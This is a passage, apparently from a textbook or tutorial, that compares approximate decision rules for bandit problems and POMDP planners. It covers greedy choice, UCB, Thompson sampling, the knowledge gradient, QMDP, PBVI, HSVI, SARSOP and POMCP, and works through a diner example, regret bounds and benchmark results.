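The Gittins index is optimal only in the classical bandit, and even there the agent must solve an optimal stopping problem for every arm. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) calls this much more demanding than Thompson sampling, one of several simple rules an agent can use instead. Each rule leaves out part of the exact calculation.

To compare them, suppose the diner has ten evenings left. She has had 304 good meals and 194 bad ones at the old restaurant, and one of each at the new one. With uniform priors, she estimates the chance of a good meal as 305/500 = 0.61 at the old restaurant and 2/4 = 0.50 at the new one. One more meal at the old restaurant would change the first estimate by at most about 0.001, so the calculations below treat it as fixed over future evenings.

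An exact planner would try the new restaurant tonight. If the meal is bad, she should go back to the old one permanently, and if it is good, she should return to the new one. This plan gives her 6.165 good meals on average, against 6.10 if she never leaves the old restaurant. With seven evenings or fewer, she should stay with the old restaurant.

### Greedy choice, with and without noise

A greedy agent pulls the arm with the highest estimated reward. She keeps the immediate reward term of the Bellman equation and drops the sum over future beliefs. With $K$ arms, she computes $K$ fractions and compares them.

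The greedy diner goes to the old restaurant, where she learns nothing that could change her mind about the new one. Her estimate for the old restaurant would fall below 0.50 only after more than 110 bad meals in a row.

Softmax choice adds noise by picking arm $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha\mu_i}$, where $\mu_i$ is the agent's estimate of the arm's value and $\alpha$ sets how strongly she favors the better-looking arm. With $\alpha=10$, the diner tries the new restaurant 25% of the time. The rule adds one exponential per arm to the computation. But she explores only by chance, because the probabilities depend on her estimates and ignore how uncertain she is about them. A restaurant she had visited 500 times would get the same 25% if its estimate were also 0.50, although she would have almost nothing left to learn about it.

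In the chapter "Bounded Agents" of their book, Evans and colleagues report that this noisy greedy rule does well on bandits. They run it for 100 pulls with $\alpha=10$ on two arms with average payoffs of 0.5 and 0.375, and find an average reward close to 0.5. But the noise never goes away, so even an agent who knew both payoffs exactly would choose the worse arm 22% of the time and average 0.472.

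### Shortening the future

A *reward-myopic* agent plans exactly, but as if only $C$ choices remained. She takes the first action of that plan, then makes a new plan for the next $C$ choices. When $C = 1$, she chooses greedily.

She ignores every reward after the look-ahead, so the amount of computation depends on $C$ and not on the real horizon. With ten Bernoulli arms and $C=3$, she has to consider 1,771 beliefs, whereas an exact planner would have to consider $10^{22}$ for 100 pulls.

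With a look-ahead of three, the diner expects 1.83 good meals from staying at the old restaurant and 1.73 from starting with the new one, so she stays. The next evening she faces the same calculation and stays again. She therefore never tries the new restaurant, even if she has years left. She would try it only with a look-ahead of eight or more. Evans and colleagues give the example of climbing a mountain. The climb may get more exhausting all the way to the summit, so an agent who looks only a few steps ahead never sees a reason to continue.

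An *update-myopic* agent counts all future rewards but assumes that she will stop learning after a few steps. In Bayes' rule, the factor $O$ weights each state by how well it explains the observation. Evans and colleagues set $O$ to 1 when the agent imagines what she will do after the cutoff, so her imagined future self still tracks how her actions change the world but ignores what she observes. In reality she keeps learning, so her model of her own future is false.

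If the cutoff is one step, this rule is called the *knowledge gradient*. With $n$ pulls left, the agent chooses the arm $i$ with the highest value of

$$\mu_i+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j \mu_j'\right],$$

where $\mu_j'$ are her estimates after she has pulled arm $i$ and seen the outcome. She acts as though she will pull once, pick the arm that then looks best, and stay with it to the end. Each Bernoulli arm has only two outcomes, so this costs little more than the greedy rule.

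One good meal would raise the diner's estimate for the new restaurant to 0.60, still below the old restaurant's 0.61. No single meal can change her choice, so the expected maximum is 0.61 wherever she eats. The knowledge gradient gives 6.10 for the old restaurant and 5.99 for the new one, so she stays at the old one, although an exact planner would try the new one.

With a cutoff of two steps, she would try the new restaurant. Two good meals in a row would raise the estimate to 0.667 and leave her eight evenings to use what she had learned. Starting there is now worth 6.12. The update-myopic diner needs to imagine only two observations to find the right choice, while the reward-myopic diner has to plan eight evenings ahead, because a discovery is worth little to her unless she can count the later meals it improves.

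### Optimism and random draws

The remaining two rules do no planning at all. They compute something from the agent's present data that favors arms she knows little about.

An *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, adds a bonus to each arm's observed success rate $\hat p_i$. After $t$ pulls in total, of which $n_i$ were on arm $i$, the agent pulls the arm with the highest

$$\hat p_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(t+1)}{n_i}}.$$

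The bonus shrinks as the agent pulls an arm and slowly grows while she neglects it, so she eventually returns to every arm. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) credits Lai and Robbins with the first use of the term, in 1985. Lattimore credits the algorithm to two independent papers from 1995, one by Agrawal and one by Katehakis and Robbins. Each step requires computing one square root per arm.

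For the diner, the bound is 0.768 for the old restaurant and 2.99 for the new one. A success rate can't exceed 1, so the 2.99 only reflects how little evidence two meals provide. She goes to the new restaurant, and it would take 22 bad meals in a row there for the old restaurant's bound to become the higher one. With ten evenings left, she therefore eats at the new restaurant every time, however the meals turn out, and expects 5.0 good meals, compared with 6.1 for the greedy diner.

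*Thompson sampling* is the modern name for Thompson's proposal to use each treatment in proportion to the probability that it is the better one. In the simple method described in the MIT slides, the agent draws one random success rate from her current Beta distribution for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The old restaurant's distribution is narrow, so its draws are almost always close to 0.61. The new restaurant's distribution is wide, and its draw is higher than the old one's 34% of the time.

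Neither UCB nor Thompson sampling uses the number of pulls left. A diner who follows UCB still goes to the new restaurant on her last evening, and one who follows Thompson sampling goes there with probability 0.34, though neither diner can use what she learns.

| Rule | Old restaurant | New restaurant | Choice with ten evenings left | Work per step with $K$ arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61 | 0.50 | Old | $K$ fractions |
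| Softmax, $\alpha=10$ | 75% | 25% | Usually old | $K$ exponentials |
| Reward-myopic, look-ahead 3 | 1.83 | 1.73 | Old | Exact plan for 3 pulls |
| Reward-myopic, look-ahead 8 | 4.88 | 4.89 | New | Exact plan for 8 pulls |
| Knowledge gradient | 6.10 | 5.99 | Old | Two outcomes for each arm |
| Update-myopic, cutoff 2 | 6.10 | 6.12 | New | Outcomes of 2 pulls |
| UCB | 0.768 | 2.99 | New | $K$ square roots |
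| Thompson sampling | 66% | 34% | Usually old | $K$ random draws |

### Guarantees for the long run

These rules have no general guarantee of being close to the exact solution. Theorists have proved results about regret, the expected shortfall compared with always pulling the best arm, and mostly about how it grows with the number of pulls $T$.

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically. Suppose the better of two Bernoulli arms succeeds with probability $p_1$ and the other with probability $p_2$, and let $\Delta=p_1-p_2$. If a policy's regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$ for every pair of arms, then for large $T$ its regret is at least about

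$$\frac{\Delta}{D}\ln T,\qquad D=p_2\ln\frac{p_2}{p_1}+(1-p_2)\ln\frac{1-p_2}{1-p_1}.$$

The logarithm comes from the risk of giving up on an arm too soon. If the agent abandons the better arm, she loses an amount proportional to $T$, so she must keep the probability of this mistake to about $1/T$. The probability that $n$ pulls will make an arm with rate $p_1$ look like one with rate $p_2$ falls roughly as $e^{-nD}$. She therefore has to pull the worse arm about $(\ln T)/D$ times, losing $\Delta$ each time.

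UCB achieves logarithmic regret. As long as each observed rate is within one bonus of the true rate, the better arm's bound is at least $p_1$, while the worse arm's bound is at most $p_2$ plus twice its bonus. The agent therefore stops pulling the worse arm once twice its bonus is less than $\Delta$. This takes about $8(\ln T)/\Delta^2$ pulls, so regret is at most about $8(\ln T)/\Delta$, plus a small constant for the rare cases when observed rates are further off.

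The bound strongly limits how fast regret grows, but it is a loose limit on the regret in any particular problem. With success rates of 0.5 and 0.7 and 1,200 pulls, the bound is 284, but always pulling the worse arm would give a regret of only 240.

Thompson sampling also has logarithmic regret. For Bernoulli arms, *Thompson Sampling* (2012) proves that it is asymptotically optimal, so its long-run regret matches the Lai–Robbins bound, including the factor $\Delta/D$. The paper compares it with UCB and two asymptotically optimal refinements of UCB, and describes it as the easiest of the three optimal rules to implement. In simulations of up to 10,000 pulls, all three had much lower regret than UCB, even over short horizons.

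### How greedy choice gets stuck

Greedy choice has no such guarantee. Suppose an agent tries each of two arms once, then always pulls the one with the higher observed success rate. The arms succeed with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5. With probability $0.3\times0.5=0.15$, the better arm fails on its first pull and the worse one succeeds. The better arm's observed rate is then zero, while the worse arm's always stays above zero, so the agent never tries the better arm again. This case alone adds 0.03 to expected regret per pull, or about 36 over 1,200 pulls.

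*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) shows that giving the agent more data at the start does much less to prevent this than one would expect, even though the better arm is very unlikely to fail all ten times if she begins with ten pulls of each. In the paper's model, customers take turns choosing between two products, and each sees every earlier customer's result. Nobody explores for the sake of those who come later, so together the customers act like one greedy agent.

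Let $N_0$ be the number of initial samples of each product. If the gap between the products is small compared with $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, the probability that no customer ever chooses the better product is at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. Collecting 100 times as much initial data may therefore reduce this lower bound only tenfold. Expected regret grows in proportion to the number of customers.

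The main theorem covers more than greedy choice. Each customer may judge a product by any number within $\sqrt{\eta/n}$ of its average, where $n$ is the number of times people have tried it and $\eta$ is a constant. This allows optimism, pessimism, extra weight on recent results and some kinds of random choice, and customers may differ from one another. If there is enough initial data to make these intervals reasonably narrow, and the gap is small in the same sense, everyone still chooses the worse product with probability at least $e^{-O(\eta)}$. Moderate optimism therefore makes failure less likely, but preventing it requires $\eta$ to grow with the logarithm of the number of customers, as it does in UCB.

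However, when $\eta$ is large enough, a few optimistic customers can provide most of the exploration that the others need. If a fraction $q$ of the customers always use the top of their interval, the regret is at most of order $T e^{-\Omega(\eta)}+\eta/q$.

Banihashem and colleagues also cite cases in which greedy choice works well. If customers differ enough and rewards depend on their characteristics in a simple way, their varied choices can replace deliberate exploration. Greedy choice can also do well when there are very many arms and many are nearly optimal, since an agent who gives up on one good arm will soon find another.

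Softmax noise prevents the agent from getting stuck, but with a fixed $\alpha$ her regret still grows in proportion to $T$. With success rates of 0.5 and 0.7 and $\alpha=10$, an agent who had learned both rates perfectly would still choose the worse arm 12% of the time.

### How far are the rules from the exact solution?

An agent with 60 pulls left may care little about how her regret would grow over a million pulls. Jacko computed the expected regret of several rules on two-armed Bernoulli bandits exactly, by working backwards through all the possible counts rather than by simulation. The greedy rule shown here, the exact planner and the knowledge gradient all use uniform priors. The results below are for arms with success rates of 0.5 and 0.7.

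| Rule | Regret after 60 pulls | After 300 | After 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planning | 2.30 | 3.86 | 4.65 |
| Knowledge gradient | 2.41 | 7.52 | 24.1 |
| UCB with 0.18 in place of 2 | 2.60 | 5.05 | 7.45 |
| Greedy | 3.27 | 14.4 | 54.4 |
| UCB | 3.96 | 13.1 | 28.6 |
| Each arm equally often | 6.0 | 30.0 | 120 |

After 60 pulls, the knowledge gradient does almost as well as exact planning, and UCB does worse than greedy choice. UCB has lower regret than greedy choice only when the horizon exceeds about 200 pulls. Over 1,200 pulls, its regret is still six times that of the exact planner. Always pulling the better arm would give 840 successes. The exact planner gets 99.4% of that, UCB 96.6% and greedy choice 93.5%.

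The knowledge gradient's regret grows almost linearly, perhaps for a reason seen in the diner's problem. Once no single result can change which arm looks better, an agent who follows this rule behaves greedily and can get stuck just as a greedy agent can.

Jacko tried different constants in UCB's bonus and found that 0.18 worked best, but the known upper bounds on regret require a constant above 1, so the most successful version has no guarantee. Theorists need a large bonus to prove that a rule never fails badly, but most of the exploration it causes is wasted on these problems.

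The exact planner's regret of 4.65 is also far below the value of about 16 that the Lai–Robbins formula gives for these arms and 1,200 pulls. The planner's regret can be lower because the formula describes regret as $T$ goes to infinity, and 1,200 pulls are too few for it to apply. With success rates of 0.7 and 0.9, the planner's regret even falls slightly, from 2.64 for a horizon of 660 pulls to 2.54 for one of 1,200.

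The exact planner is optimal on average over the prior, so another rule can do better for a particular pair of arms. With success rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and 60 pulls, the knowledge gradient has a regret of 2.31, compared with 2.33 for the exact planner. With rates of 0.1 and 0.3, Jacko found that the knowledge gradient had the lowest regret of all the rules he tested. An agent who knew in advance that both rates were low should use a different prior, which would change the exact planner's policy.

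Jacko's comparison leaves out Thompson sampling and other randomized rules. A problem with two arms and two pulls is small enough to work out by hand. If both arms have uniform priors, an agent who chooses at random expects 1 success. An exact planner stays after a success and switches after a failure, so she expects 1.083, and greedy choice gives the same result. Thompson sampling gives 1.028, a third of the possible improvement, because the agent often leaves an arm that has just succeeded or stays with one that has just failed. UCB tries each arm once, so it does no better than choosing at random. Thompson sampling and UCB therefore do worse than greedy choice over two pulls, even though they have the best long-run guarantees.

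Evans and colleagues compare update-myopic agents with optimal ones on two arms with success rates of 0.4 and 0.6, and find similar scores. But they use only ten runs of five pulls for each agent. With so few pulls, two equally good agents would typically differ by about 0.1 in average reward by chance, and the expected gain from always pulling the better arm instead of choosing at random is also only 0.1. The test could therefore hardly have detected a difference, and Evans and colleagues ask readers how they would find stronger evidence. They also cite work showing that update-myopic planning does well on bandits in general and fits how people choose in them.

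### Repairing greedy choice

An agent can avoid most of the greedy rule's losses by exploring for a limited time. One of Jacko's combined rules chooses the arm with the fewest failures for the first $\sqrt{4T}$ of $T$ pulls, then switches to greedy choice. With 1,200 pulls, the first stage lasts about 69 pulls. For arms with success rates of 0.5 and 0.7, this reduces the regret of greedy choice from 54.4 to 6.77, which is also lower than the regret of either version of UCB in the table.

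Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, keep the greedy rule throughout but change the estimates. After trying each arm once, the agent pulls the one with the highest

$$\frac{S_i+a}{N_i+b},$$

where $S_i$ and $N_i$ are the arm's successes and pulls, and $a$ and $b$ are imaginary successes and pulls. If the diner adds one imaginary good meal to each restaurant, so that $a=b=1$, the old restaurant scores 0.611 and the new one 0.667. She tries the new one, and if the meal is bad its score falls to 0.5 and she goes back, as an exact planner would.

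Zhou and colleagues divide the regret into two parts. One comes from settling permanently on a worse arm and grows in proportion to $T$. The other comes from testing arms before giving up on them and does not depend on $T$. Adding more imaginary successes makes the agent slower to give up on an arm, which exponentially reduces the probability of settling on the wrong one but increases the regret from testing. With a short horizon, accepting a small risk of getting stuck can be better than exploring more to remove it.

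In their experiments, greedy rules with well-chosen values of $a$ and $b$ matched or outperformed Thompson sampling and other modern methods. The formulas in the theory behind these greedy rules hold in a limit where the amount of imaginary data grows and the gaps between arms shrink, so they do not strictly guarantee anything about a diner who adds a single imaginary meal.

### When the agent has to walk to the information

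Evans and colleagues argue that bandits suit update-myopic agents because the agent can test any arm at any time. Even with a cutoff of one step, she considers the value of every observation she could make next. The diner's problem shows a limit of this rule, because two observations can be valuable together when neither is valuable alone. The rule fails more seriously when the agent cannot make the useful observation yet.

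They illustrate this with a problem called *Restaurant Search*. Someone without a phone is looking for a place to eat in a foreign city. She can judge a restaurant's quality only by walking right up to it and seeing how busy it is. Quality ranges from 0 to 5, and each step reduces her utility by 0.01.

| Restaurant | What she knows | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | Its quality is 3 | 3 |
| B and C | Each is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 2.5 |
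| D and E, side by side some blocks away | One is 5 and the other is 0 | 2.5 |

An optimal agent walks to D and E, sees which one is great, and eats there. Even if this takes 50 extra steps, she gets 4.5, more than the 3 she could get at A.

An update-myopic agent whose cutoff is shorter than the walk imagines arriving at D and E and being unable to tell them apart. To her, each is worth 2.5 minus the utility she loses by walking. She therefore goes to A, or looks at B or C if one is close enough. Looking at B first is worth about 3.5 to her, because she can eat there if it turns out to be a 4 or a 5 and otherwise go back to A. She still learns from what she sees on the way, and would notice that D and E were worth checking if her route brought her close to them, but she never sets out to check them.

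A reward-myopic agent may do even worse. If no restaurant is within her look-ahead, she sees only the penalty for walking and has no reason to go anywhere.

A longer cutoff would solve the problem only if it covered the whole walk. In a general POMDP, each extra step can multiply the number of histories she has to consider, and she adopted the cutoff to avoid that growth.

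## How do planners approximate larger POMDPs?

In Restaurant Search, a cutoff helps only if it covers the whole walk to the useful information. Planners for larger POMDPs therefore save work in other ways. The crudest assume that the agent's uncertainty is about to disappear. Better methods account for continuing uncertainty but plan for only some of the beliefs or histories that could arise.

### Assuming that the state will soon be visible

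A shortcut called *QMDP* starts from the MDP that would result if the agent could see the state. Solving this MDP gives a value $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally with full sight from then on. At belief $b$, the agent chooses the action with the highest average

$$\sum_s b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a).$$

The *most-likely-state rule* is even simpler. The agent takes the action that would be best in the state it considers most probable. Both rules take little computation because an MDP can be solved in polynomial time. Under both, the agent still updates its belief after every observation.

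The classic Tiger problem shows what can go wrong. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an illustration. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. Listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door. Suppose the agent can also wait for a turn, which gives it no information. Suppose the rewards are −1 for listening, 0 for waiting, 10 for finding the treasure and −100 for meeting the tiger, with a discount factor of 0.95.

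An agent that could see the tiger would open the safe door every turn, for a discounted total of 200. QMDP therefore values everything after the current turn at $0.95\times200=190$, whatever the agent does now. If both doors are equally likely to hide the tiger, waiting is worth 190, listening 189 and opening a door 145. The agent waits, which leaves its belief unchanged, so it waits again on every later turn and never opens a door.

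The best policy is to listen until one door has two more reports of the tiger than the other, and then open the door with fewer reports. A QMDP agent will not give up reward to get this information because it assumes that it will know the state next turn anyway.

| Rule | First action | Expected discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning | Listen | 19.4 |
| QMDP | Wait | 0 |
| Most likely state | Open either door | −900 |

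Spaan writes that QMDP policies will not take informative actions, but they sometimes do so by accident. When the agent cannot wait, listening is the least penalized way to pass a turn. The QMDP agent then listens until it is more than 90% sure, which happens once it has heard two more reports for one door than for the other, and so it follows the best policy.

In a bandit, QMDP is the same as greedy choice. Pulling an arm doesn't change the success rates, so if the agent will know those rates after this pull, as QMDP assumes, its expected future reward is the same whichever arm it pulls now. Only the immediate reward can affect the choice.

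### Planning for selected beliefs

Point-based value iteration, or PBVI, takes future uncertainty into account but plans for only a finite set of beliefs. The planner that Pineau and colleagues introduced in 2003 starts with the agent's initial belief and alternates between two operations:

- **Backup:** For each belief in the set, the planner finds the best first action, and for each observation that might follow, the best of the plans it already has. It stores one vector for the resulting plan. It repeats this for as many steps as the horizon requires.
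- **Expansion:** From each belief in the set, the planner simulates one step with every action and computes the beliefs that result. It adds the one farthest from the beliefs already in the set, which roughly doubles the set each time.

Suppose the diner with two evenings left thinks the new restaurant is equally likely to be superb or poor, so $q=1/2$. If the set contains only this belief, the planner's only plan for the last evening is to visit the old restaurant, which is the better choice at $q=1/2$. The planner therefore chooses the old restaurant on the first evening too, for an expected total of 1.10 good meals.

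Now suppose the planner simulates a good meal at the new restaurant and adds the resulting belief, $q=0.9$. At this belief, the best plan for the last evening is to visit the new restaurant, so the planner now has a vector for each restaurant. When it backs up $q=1/2$ again, it can combine them into the optimal plan, which is to go to the new restaurant first, return after a good meal, and otherwise go to the old one. This plan is worth 1.185 good meals.

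Choosing the best continuation for each observation separately avoids the combinations that make exact value iteration intractable. With 100 beliefs and 100 vectors, a backup in the laser tag problem takes 1.5 million belief-vector comparisons (100 beliefs × 5 actions × 30 observations × 100 vectors). It then keeps at most 100 vectors, one for each belief.

Each vector also gives the value of its plan at every other belief, so the planner can use it for beliefs outside the set. With a grid, the planner stores only a number at each point and has to estimate the values in between. If the planner starts from pessimistic values, its estimate never exceeds the true optimum.

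The error depends on how well the set covers the beliefs the agent can reach. Let $\delta_B$ be the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest belief in the set, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Pineau and colleagues prove that, for any horizon, the error is at most

$$\frac{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\delta_B}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest immediate rewards. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because choosing the wrong plan can affect all later rewards. The other arises because each backup adds a new error to those it inherits.

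The bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it equals $100\,\delta_B$, while the largest possible total reward is 10. To guarantee an error below 1, the planner would need a point within 0.005 of every value of $q$ the diner might reach. The number of points needed to cover all beliefs this densely grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method depends on a few points being enough to cover the reachable beliefs.

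The choice of belief points matters more in larger problems. Pineau and colleagues report that randomly chosen beliefs work reasonably well in problems with fewer than about 20 states but poorly in those with more than 100. In two robot navigation problems, several ways of simulating reachable beliefs did equally well. In a laser tag problem with 870 states, choosing distant beliefs clearly worked best.

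Distant rewards count less, so a planner can also tolerate larger errors at beliefs that take many steps to reach. Smith and Simmons (2012), in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms*, derive a bound that allows wider spacing there but requires more updates and gives a looser guarantee. Their proof accounts only for the number of steps, not for how likely the agent is to reach a belief. They found that planners that ignore this likelihood perform worse in practice.

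PBVI eases the curse of history by stopping the number of plans from multiplying at every step. It helps less when there are many states, because each vector has an entry for every state and the computation needed to update it can grow with the square of the number of states. Pineau and colleagues report that the number of states was the next obstacle, which they had not expected.

### Bounds from above and below

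PBVI finds a plan and a lower bound on the optimal value, but its result doesn't show how much better another plan might be. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI, 2004) adds an upper bound. In *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*, Smith and Simmons (2012) initialize this bound by assuming, as QMDP does, that the agent can see the state. Extra information can't make an optimal agent worse off, so the resulting value is never below the optimal value.

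The planner explores forward from the initial belief, always following the action with the highest upper bound. In the diner's problem at $q=1/2$, suppose the planner computes its first upper bounds as if she will know the truth by the second evening. The bounds are then 1.275 for starting at the old restaurant and 1.225 for starting at the new one.

The planner therefore examines the old restaurant first. The diner would learn nothing there and could expect only 0.55 good meals on the second evening, so the old restaurant's upper bound falls to 1.10. The new restaurant now has the higher bound. The planner then examines what happens after a good or a bad meal there, which lowers that bound to 1.185. This is also the value of a plan the planner has found, so the upper and lower bounds agree and the plan is optimal.

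If the planner chose the action with the highest lower bound instead, it might never switch away from an inferior action, because more work on that action could only raise its lower bound. Choosing the action with the highest upper bound avoids this, because an inferior action's upper bound eventually drops below that of a better one.

After choosing an action, the planner follows the observation that contributes most to the uncertainty at the start, weighted by probability. It can stop exploring sooner at distant beliefs because discounting allows a wider gap between the bounds there. If the target gap at the start is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.95, a gap of 1 is acceptable 45 steps ahead. The planner then updates both bounds as it returns to the start.

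Whenever the planner stops, the regret of its current policy is at most the gap at the initial belief. Smith and Simmons also prove that the gap eventually becomes as small as desired, but their upper bound on the time this takes is exponential. With 13 actions, 2 observations, a discount factor of 0.95 and an initial gap of 20, reaching a gap of 0.1 could take about $10^{149}$ updates. They note that the method is much faster in practice. In laser tag, HSVI needed 39 seconds to match the score that PBVI reached after 50 hours, apparently on a comparable computer. On smaller problems, the two were much closer.

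SARSOP (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008), developed for robot planning, restricts the search further by concentrating on beliefs that the agent would reach under an optimal policy. The optimal policy is not known in advance, so SARSOP improves its estimate of these beliefs as it improves the policy.

For example, suppose the diner has three evenings left and starts at $q=1/2$. After two bad meals at the new restaurant, $q$ would fall to 0.012. PBVI might add this belief because it is reachable. But after one bad meal, the best policy is to return to the old restaurant for the remaining two evenings, so a diner who follows that policy never reaches this belief. SARSOP is designed to avoid spending time on such beliefs.

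### Searching from the current belief

PBVI, HSVI and SARSOP usually compute a policy before the agent starts. An online planner instead searches from the agent's current belief, chooses one action, and searches again after the next observation. POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, searches by simulating possible futures. Curtis and colleagues describe it as combining random sampling with tree search.

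POMCP represents the belief by a collection of sampled states. If the diner thinks the new restaurant is equally likely to be superb or poor, the planner might keep 1,000 imaginary restaurants, about 500 of each kind. For each simulation, it draws one of them and imagines a series of evenings there. A tree records the histories it has simulated. At a history it has visited before, the planner chooses the action with the highest

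$$\bar r_a+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average total reward that followed action $a$ in earlier simulations, $N$ is the number of visits to the history, $n_a$ is the number of times the planner chose $a$ there, and $c$ is a constant. This is an upper confidence bound like the one for bandits. The simulator then draws an observation.

When a simulation reaches a new history, the planner adds that history to the tree and completes the simulation with a simple policy, such as choosing actions at random. It then updates the averages for the actions it took. After many simulations, the real agent takes the action with the highest average.

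The UCB diner with ten evenings left did badly because each exploratory meal used up a real evening. When planning with POMCP, she only simulates these meals, so exploring too much wastes computing time instead.

Suppose the diner now has a good meal at the new restaurant. The planner can update its belief by simulating a meal at each imaginary restaurant and keeping only the restaurants where the simulated meal is good. About 450 of the 500 superb restaurants and 50 of the 500 poor ones remain, so about nine tenths of those left are superb, which matches the result from Bayes' rule.

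Sampling eases both the curse of dimensionality and the curse of history. If 60 yes-or-no features describe the state, there are about $10^{18}$ states, and a PBVI vector would need an entry for each one. POMCP needs only a simulator and a manageable number of samples. It also concentrates on histories that appear likely or promising in its simulations, so its search tree need not include all the others.

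But samples can miss important states. If a state has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a set of 1,000 samples will leave it out about 90% of the time, and the planner will then ignore it even if it would be disastrous. Having many possible observations is also a problem, because the simulations may spread over so many branches that they visit few histories more than once.

DESPOT, another online planner, limits branching by sampling a fixed number of scenarios in advance. A scenario specifies an initial state and all the chance outcomes that will follow, so within a scenario each sequence of actions leads to only one sequence of observations. With 5 actions and 30 observations, a complete search over 5 steps has 76 billion histories. With 500 scenarios, it has at most about 1.6 million. This limit still grows exponentially with the horizon, but it does not depend on the number of possible observations.

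These planners offer weaker evidence that a policy is good. In *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025) note that methods such as POMCP and DESPOT often provide a statistical lower bound on a policy's value but typically no upper bound on the best possible value. For example, simulations can show that a medical treatment plan works well on average, but not whether a much better plan exists.

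Curtis and colleagues used a cruder online method for their larger problems. Their planner replaces the uncertain problem with a deterministic one, solves it, and plans again after each observation. They used it on a mobile robot that had to find an apple in a furnished room. This is fast, but the best plan for the deterministic problem may not be the best for the real one.

### What solvers with guarantees achieved in 2025

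Krale and colleagues tested SARSOP on 14 benchmark problems with between 2 and 12,545 states. Within an hour, it solved five of them to within a small chosen error. On the other nine, the gap between the upper and lower bounds still ranged from 6% to 135% of the lower bound, even with the best of three starting points for the upper bound.

The number of states predicted difficulty poorly. In RockSample, a rover decides which rocks to examine with a noisy sensor and which to sample. SARSOP solved a version with 201 states in about a second, but a maintenance problem with only 16 states took more than ten minutes with the usual upper bound. The rover is uncertain only about the initial condition of the rocks, whereas components in the maintenance problem keep breaking down, so the agent's uncertainty keeps returning unless it pays for inspections.

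Finding a good policy is often easier than proving that it is good. The value of any one policy gives a lower bound on the best achievable value, but an upper bound has to hold for every possible policy. On Hallway2, a robot navigation problem with 92 states, SARSOP found a policy worth 0.34 in 20 minutes, while the best upper bound that Krale and colleagues computed separately was 0.88. The policy could therefore be nearly optimal, or it could earn less than half of what is possible.

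Krale and colleagues improve the upper bound by assuming that the agent sees the state later. In their example, an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing which of two equally likely states it is in. It can also wait, but waiting gives no information, and the state switches with probability 0.2. The agent should guess immediately, for an expected reward of 0.5.

| When the agent supposedly learns the state | Upper bound with $\gamma=0.95$ |
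|---|---|
| Immediately after acting, as in QMDP | 0.95 |
| One step late | 0.76 |
| Two steps late | 0.61 |

With a delay, the agent learns only what the state used to be, which is less useful because the state may have changed since. The calculation takes longer as the delay grows. For Hallway2, it took 5 seconds with a one-step delay and 52 seconds with a two-step delay. Krale and colleagues found that starting SARSOP from the tighter bound usually led to smaller gaps on the larger problems, although on the very largest the extra calculation could take up too much of the available time.

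Planners have improved on the largest RockSample problem, which has 12,545 states, since HSVI first appeared. The original HSVI took almost three hours on a Pentium III to find a policy with an average reward of 15.1. In 2025, SARSOP reached 20.9 in 20 minutes. Both faster computers and better algorithms contributed to the newer result. The optimum could still be as high as 27.2.

All these guarantees assume discounted rewards. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) extends HSVI to agents that maximize the probability of ever reaching a goal. The extended algorithm's upper and lower bounds on this probability are valid throughout the search. But no algorithm can bring such bounds arbitrarily close together on every problem, because approximating the undiscounted optimum is undecidable in general.

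### The same goal can produce different behavior

Smith and Simmons compare three planners on the laser tag problem. Under each planner, the robot starts with the same belief, updates it with the same model and receives the same rewards: 10 for tagging its opponent, −10 for a failed attempt and −1 for each move.

| Planner | Runs in which the robot tags its opponent | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
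| QMDP | 17% | −16.8 |
| PBVI | 59% | −9.2 |
| HSVI | 100% | −6.4 |

The QMDP robot has the same goal as the HSVI robot, but someone who watched it and assumed that it planned optimally might conclude that it did not much want to catch its opponent. Behaviour differs even more clearly in the Tiger problem, where three agents have the same belief and rewards, but one listens, another waits forever and the third opens a door at once.

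A robot's policy can also depend on how long it has to plan. A robot that must act after ten seconds may follow a different HSVI policy from one that can plan for an hour, even if both have the same preferences and beliefs. An observer who wants to infer a robot's preferences from its actions therefore needs to know something about how it plans and how long it can plan.

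## Which approximations do people and other real agents use?

Researchers often draw conclusions about people directly from the difficulty of exact planning. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, for example, argues that humans and animals must use heuristics because balancing exploration and exploitation perfectly is intractable in all but the simplest problems. One way to test this argument is to give people a bandit problem that a computer can solve exactly. If intractability were the only obstacle, they should play it optimally.

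### A bandit small enough to solve

*A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems* (Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers, 2008) analyzed data from 451 people at the University of Amsterdam, who each played 20 bandit games. Each game consisted of 15 choices among four arms, and each choice either paid out or did not. The arms' success rates came from a Beta(2,2) distribution and stayed the same throughout a game. The screen showed how often each arm had succeeded and failed, so players didn't have to remember the counts.

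The counting formula for Bernoulli bandits gives 490,314 beliefs for this problem. Because the four arms are interchangeable, many of these beliefs are equivalent, and Steyvers and colleagues report needing only 35,876 game states, which a computer can handle easily.

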